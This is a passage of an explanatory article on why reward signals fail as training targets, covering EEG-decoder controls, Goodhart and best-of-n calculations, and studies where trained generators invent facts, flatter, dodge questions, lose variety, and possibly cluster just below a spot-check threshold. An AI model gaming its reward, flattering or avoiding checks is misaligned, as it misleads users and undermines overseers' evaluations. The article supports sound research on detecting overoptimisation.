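Researchers first have to make sure that a decoder isn't just recognising images from its training data. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, examined a dataset in which ten people each saw the same 72 images 72 times. Of the 19 papers that used it to identify what kind of object people were looking at, 18 tested their decoders on new recordings of images already in the training data. This inflated accuracy by an estimated 4.5% to 7.4%. With the same procedure, decoders could even identify meaningless categories that Kilgallen and colleagues had made up. The Helsinki team guarded against this in 2020 by leaving out training data that contained responses to the test images.

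A study that aimed to show that brain signals can train a generator to produce what people prefer would need several more controls:

| Control | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Have the people in the recordings choose what they prefer, without telling them what to look for | The decoder detects an assigned target or a positive tone |
| Test the decoder on new outputs and in a later session | It recognises particular images, or conditions on the day of recording |
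| Swap in real EEG from a different trial | The EEG helps for reasons unrelated to the person's reaction to that output |
| Swap in another person's EEG for the same output | The signal reflects the output, not this person's taste |
| Compare with a strong reward model, and with gaze and response times | Cheaper information works just as well |
| Retry at random and retry every time, in systems that revise outputs | The extra attempts cause the improvement |
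| Train a second generator on the same people's button presses, and have them compare the results blind | The decoder's errors outweigh the effort it saves |

Swapping in a different real EEG recording is a stricter test than using random noise, as Harada and Oseki did, because the swapped recording still looks like EEG. *Brain-to-Image Generation* recommends shuffled controls of this kind.

The comparison with button presses would show whether the equipment is worth using. If a decoder is right 81% of the time and its errors are random, detecting a small preference takes about 2.7 times as many decoded choices as button presses. Decoding might still save time, since the Helsinki participants saw two faces a second, faster than most people could judge and click. But the total would have to include the time spent fitting the cap and collecting ratings to calibrate the decoder. For someone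 who can't press a button, a fairer comparison would be with an eye tracker that lets them select "yes" or "no" by looking at it.

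## Why can a signal that predicts preference fail as a training target?

Developers test a reward signal on ordinary outputs, but training pushes the generator toward unusual outputs that score highly. A flaw that affects one output in 50 hardly changes the test result, yet training can make it appear in almost every output. In 2026 experiments on small language models, two reward models predicted choices equally well, but generators trained with one learned to invent facts, while those trained with the other learned to avoid answering. Image generators trained on preference scores can lose most of their range of styles. Penalizing drift from the original model slows the damage, and checking some outputs against a better measure during training has reduced it.

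### Choosing the best of many

The simplest case is best-of-n selection by proxy score. Suppose that the proxy and people's true preference both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a correlation of 0.7. Such a proxy would put about 75% of random pairs in the right order, which is typical of the reward models described earlier. An output that is s standard deviations above average on the proxy is then, on average, 0.7 × s standard deviations above average in truth. So

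true gain = 0.7 × expected highest proxy score among n outputs

The highest of 4 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 above. The true quality of the highest-scoring output is above average by about 0.7 times as much, which is 0.72 standard deviations with 4 outputs, 1.76 with 100 and 2.70 with 10,000. In this case, selecting from more outputs always helps, but each additional output helps less.

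The outcome can be very different if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy adds a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation, an output that scores 6 points above average has, on average, 3 points of quality and 3 of error. Only about 1 output in 90,000 scores that high. But if 1 output in 1,000 has an error of 6 points or more, nearly all the outputs that score that high do so because of the error, and their true quality is close to average.

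Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors in a score are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common, pushing the score ever higher eventually brings no gain in quality. True quality keeps rising if the errors are independent and light-tailed. The scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, so heavy tails may not be the usual problem today. But the light-tailed result also requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice.

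### A flaw in one output out of 50

Errors in a reward model often follow a pattern. Suppose that 1 output in 50 contains a flattering line, which raises the reward model's score but makes people like the output less. The chance that a batch of n outputs contains at least one such output is 1 − 0.98^n. Assume also that a flattering output always scores highest when the batch contains one, and that its true quality is one standard deviation below average.

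| Outputs to choose from | Chance that a flattering one is available | True gain without the flaw | True gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 17% | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 64% | 1.57 | −0.06 |
| 100 | 87% | 1.76 | −0.63 |

With the flaw, the true gain peaks when the developer picks from about 9 outputs. With 50, picking at random would do slightly better. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem. Only 4% of random pairs contain exactly one flattering output, so the flaw can lower the proxy's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Such patterns have appeared in real products, including the excess goodbyes from Meta's assistant and the flattery in ChatGPT's withdrawn update.

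A proxy can also be wrong without doing any harm. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a proxy adds the same constant to every true score. It still ranks outputs perfectly, so selection works as well as it would with the true scores. The damage depends on whether the errors favour outputs that training can find, so a better test result doesn't guarantee a better training target. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before they answer consistently beat those that don't on test data, but this advantage often reverses when developers train generators against them.

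### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a generator against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the true score.

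The true score first rose and then fell. The researchers described the curves using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: true gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how fast the true score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 outputs. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

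One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge". Out of 100, it gave its highest score to an answer about a tornado. The top answer's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its true score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to patterns that stop holding for unusual outputs. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because the true score would then keep rising. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Larger generators gained less from training but did not overoptimise more.

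DPO has the same problem, although it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits the results of DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's choices. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality.

### What current reward models teach

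*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, using two 8-billion-parameter reward models to supply the true scores. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in the true scores. The true scores levelled off instead of falling.

The researchers matched two proxies, one built on a Qwen model and one on a Llama model, so that each ranked 79.8% of test pairs correctly. Neither could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident details, and the Llama proxy to displays of diligence. The researchers then asked the trained generators ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

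| Generator and proxy | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained with the Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained with the Llama proxy | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama, trained with the Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% |
| Llama, trained with the Llama proxy | 30% | 98% |

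The generators that avoided answering typically explained how to look up the answer. Sycophancy hardly changed, because the proxies neither rewarded nor penalised it.

In other recent tests, performance fell as training continued. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a generator with rubric scores on medical questions and tested it on a separate, harder medical test. Its test score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the rubric reward climbed to 72%. On science questions, the test score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

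*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a reward that the model could raise by sounding like a lawyer. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. The answers also grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

### Higher scores and fewer styles

Image generators can overoptimise by making every picture look alike. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, using 3,200 prompts that asked for particular faces, art styles, layouts, and kinds of light and colour. They trained the generator FLUX.1 with Flow-GRPO, using HPSv2.1 as the reward, and also tried adding a second reward from CLIP, which measures how well the image matches the prompt.

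| Measure | Original | Trained on HPSv2.1 | Trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Range of art styles | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
| Range of layouts | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.506 |
| Range of light and colour | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.316 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.276 |
| GenEval (objects, counts and positions) | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 |

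When trained with HPSv2.1 as the only reward, the generator lost three-quarters of its measured range of styles. This loss also meant that it failed to follow some prompts, since a request for a black-and-white picture could produce the same glossy look as other requests. A separate aesthetic score fell from 6.42 to 5.89 while the HPSv2.1 score rose.

Chen and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model. Adding "realistic" to a prompt had lowered HPSv2.1's score for overly glossy images, so their method learns a similar adjustment to the reward model's representation of the prompt and keeps it fixed while the generator trains. The HPSv2.1 score rose to 0.343, and the range of styles was 0.253, wider than the original generator's. The same team designed the method and the variety test, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

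### Repeated training on selected outputs

Some developers repeatedly train a generator on its own best outputs, which compounds any preference in how they select those outputs. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split between vivid and muted images, suppose everyone gives their favourite kind 2 points and the other kind none. The average reward is then 1.2 for vivid images and 0.8 for muted. If the developers select outputs in proportion to e^reward, each round multiplies the odds of a vivid image by e^0.4, or about 1.5. A generator that starts with equal numbers of both kinds makes 98% vivid images after ten rounds.

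Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied what happens if each selection instead follows one person's taste, drawn at random. With two groups, the new share of any output is

old share × [q × e^(r₁) / average of e^(r₁) + (1 − q) × e^(r₂) / average of e^(r₂)]

where q is the first group's share of the selections and r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' rewards. In the example, q is 0.6 and the share of vivid images settles at about 63%. As vivid images become more common, choosing one raises their share by less, while a muted image chosen by the other group makes a bigger difference. The result gets closer to 60% as the two tastes become more distinct. If they are too similar, the generator settles on a compromise.

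The proof assumes that each new generator reproduces the selected outputs perfectly. Falahati and colleagues also tested the idea with a real image generator, which made small pictures in ten classes, such as aeroplanes. Each simulated preference favoured one class. In every round, the generator made 50,000 pictures, of which 2,500 were selected. The researchers measured variety by entropy, which can be converted into the number of equally common classes that would give the same variety.

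| Preferences and their shares of the selections | Equivalent number of equally common classes |
|---|---|
| One preference | 1.0 |
| Two, 30% and 70% | 1.0 |
| Two, 40% and 60% | 2.2 |
| Two, 50% each | 3.0 |
| Five, 20% each | 5.4 |

When preferences had equal shares of the selections, the images stayed varied, and their quality improved as the number of preferences grew. But a preference with 30% of the selections nearly disappeared, although under the ideal theory it would have kept roughly 30% of the pictures. Selecting according to different people's tastes therefore helps, but it may not protect a minority taste unless developers give it more weight.

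### Limiting drift

The drift penalty applies to any change from the starting model, whether the change is good or bad. If a flattering line goes from appearing in 1 output in 50 to appearing in every output, the KL divergence is only ln 50, or about 3.9. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.39 points of reward, so flattery raises the total score if the reward model gives it more than that.

Heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty almost useless. Suppose one output in a million wrongly gets a score of 10,000, and training raises its frequency to one in a thousand. The average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.006. True quality hardly changes, because 999 of every 1,000 outputs are the same as before.

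In experiments, the penalty mostly limits how far training goes. Gao and colleagues found that it stopped training earlier but gave no better true score for the same amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with making quality level off instead of fall. When they loosened it, the true score fell slightly from its peak, by 0.07 standard deviations. In *Better Call Reward*, however, accuracy on 84 test questions dropped from 50% to 33% while the recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01, so watching only the drift would have given a developer little warning.

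### Combining rewards and reward models

A second reward helps if it measures something the first misses. Adding CLIP restored much of FLUX.1's variety, but the range of styles was still a quarter narrower than before training. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports training another generator, Janus-Pro, with a preference reward, an object detector or both. The combination gave steadier results, but every version still produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs.

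None of the rewards reliably penalised such faults. The researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible fault. HPS scored the image without the fault higher 53% of the time, which is close to chance, and ImageReward did so 68% of the time. They then used about 200 example images to write a better prompt for a vision-language model, which reached 80%. Adding this model's score to the preference reward and the object detector raised realism on a benchmark from 0.48 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52. The new reward worked because someone had first identified the quality that the other rewards missed.

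Using several reward models for the same quality is less dependable. Wang and colleagues took the lower of two proxies' scores as the reward, so that an output had to satisfy both, but the results were worse than with one proxy. They also tried a length penalty and several kinds of spot check, in which the true score replaced the proxy score and the generator lost extra points if the proxy score had been far too high. Two AI judges compared the trained generator's replies with the starting model's.

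| Defence | Judges preferred the trained generator |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |
| Lower of two proxies' scores | 61.4% |
| Random checks on 2% of outputs, with large fines | 67.2% |
| Random checks on 20% of outputs, with small fines | 71.4% |
| Checks where the two proxies disagreed, about 8% of outputs | 73.1% |

The second proxy was thus harmful as part of the reward but useful for deciding which outputs to check. *GARDO* (2025) applies the same idea to images, treating strong disagreement between reward models as a sign that their scores are unreliable. But generators may learn to avoid such checks. Wang and colleagues found slightly more outputs than expected just below the disagreement level that triggered a check, although this could have been chance.

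### Fresh labels

The spot checks used a stronger reward model, but people could also do them by labelling new outputs during training. Developers can then retrain the reward model on these labels, so that it learns about faults that were rare in the original data. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that each doubling of the number of rounds of retraining adds the same amount to the true score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from ten to twenty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

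Collecting more labels before training also has diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then used them to choose from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best true gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by about 40%. Their theory also implies that the drift developers can safely allow grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels.

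### Stopping in time

Early stopping needs a measure that training doesn't try to raise. In *Rubric Dropout*, stopping at step 240 would have kept the best medical score, but nobody could have told from the reward that anything had changed. Early stopping also leaves the reward's errors in place, as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out about image generators. It only limits how far training can exploit them, so the generator misses any improvement that a better reward would have allowed.

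Most of these experiments used benchmarks or larger reward models as the separate measure. Human judgments may be a better choice, because those measures can share errors with the proxy. Collecting them takes modest work, since developers have to compare only a few saved versions of the generator. About 400 independent comparisons between two versions give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. But a version chosen as the best of 20 will have won partly by luck, so developers should test it again on new prompts. They should also ask people to check anything they would miss at a glance, such as factual accuracy.
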